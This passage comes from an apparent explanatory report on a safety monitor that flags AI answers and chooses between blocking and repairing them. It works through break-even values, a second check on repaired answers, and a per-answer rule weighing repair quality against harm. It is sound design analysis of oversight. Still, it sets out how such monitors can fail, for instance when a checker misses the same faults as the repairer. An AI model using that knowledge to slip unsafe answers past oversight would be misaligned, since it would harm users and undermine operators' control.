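The ranking flips twice, although the monitor flags the same answers in every row. It can flip again if the service tells users about each repair and keeps the drafts. Suppose this restores the lost signal, and users lose 0.1 of an answer more from a block than from a repair. The break-even value then rises to 33, so repair is better at L = 20.

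#### Checking repairs and choosing case by case

The service can improve the result further by checking every repaired answer and blocking those that fail. If this second check stops 60% of the answers that are still unsafe but also 10% of the safe ones, 1.8 unsafe answers remain instead of 4.5. Excluding the burden on users and the lost signal, the break-even value rises from 29 to 65. This works only if the second check can detect faults that the repair left behind. A classifier that misses the same faults as the repairing model would block some good answers without making the rest much safer.

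The service also doesn't have to treat all flagged answers alike. If p is the probability that a flagged answer is actually safe, and we again count only the safe answers' usefulness, repair is better when

k · p > e · L · (1 − p)

With the same repair quality and L = 100, which might apply to an overdose, the monitor should repair an answer only if it is at least 86% likely to be safe. With L = 2, which might apply to a rude phrase, 11% is enough. The developer would have to measure k and e separately for each subject, because a model that reliably removes insults may get a dose wrong.
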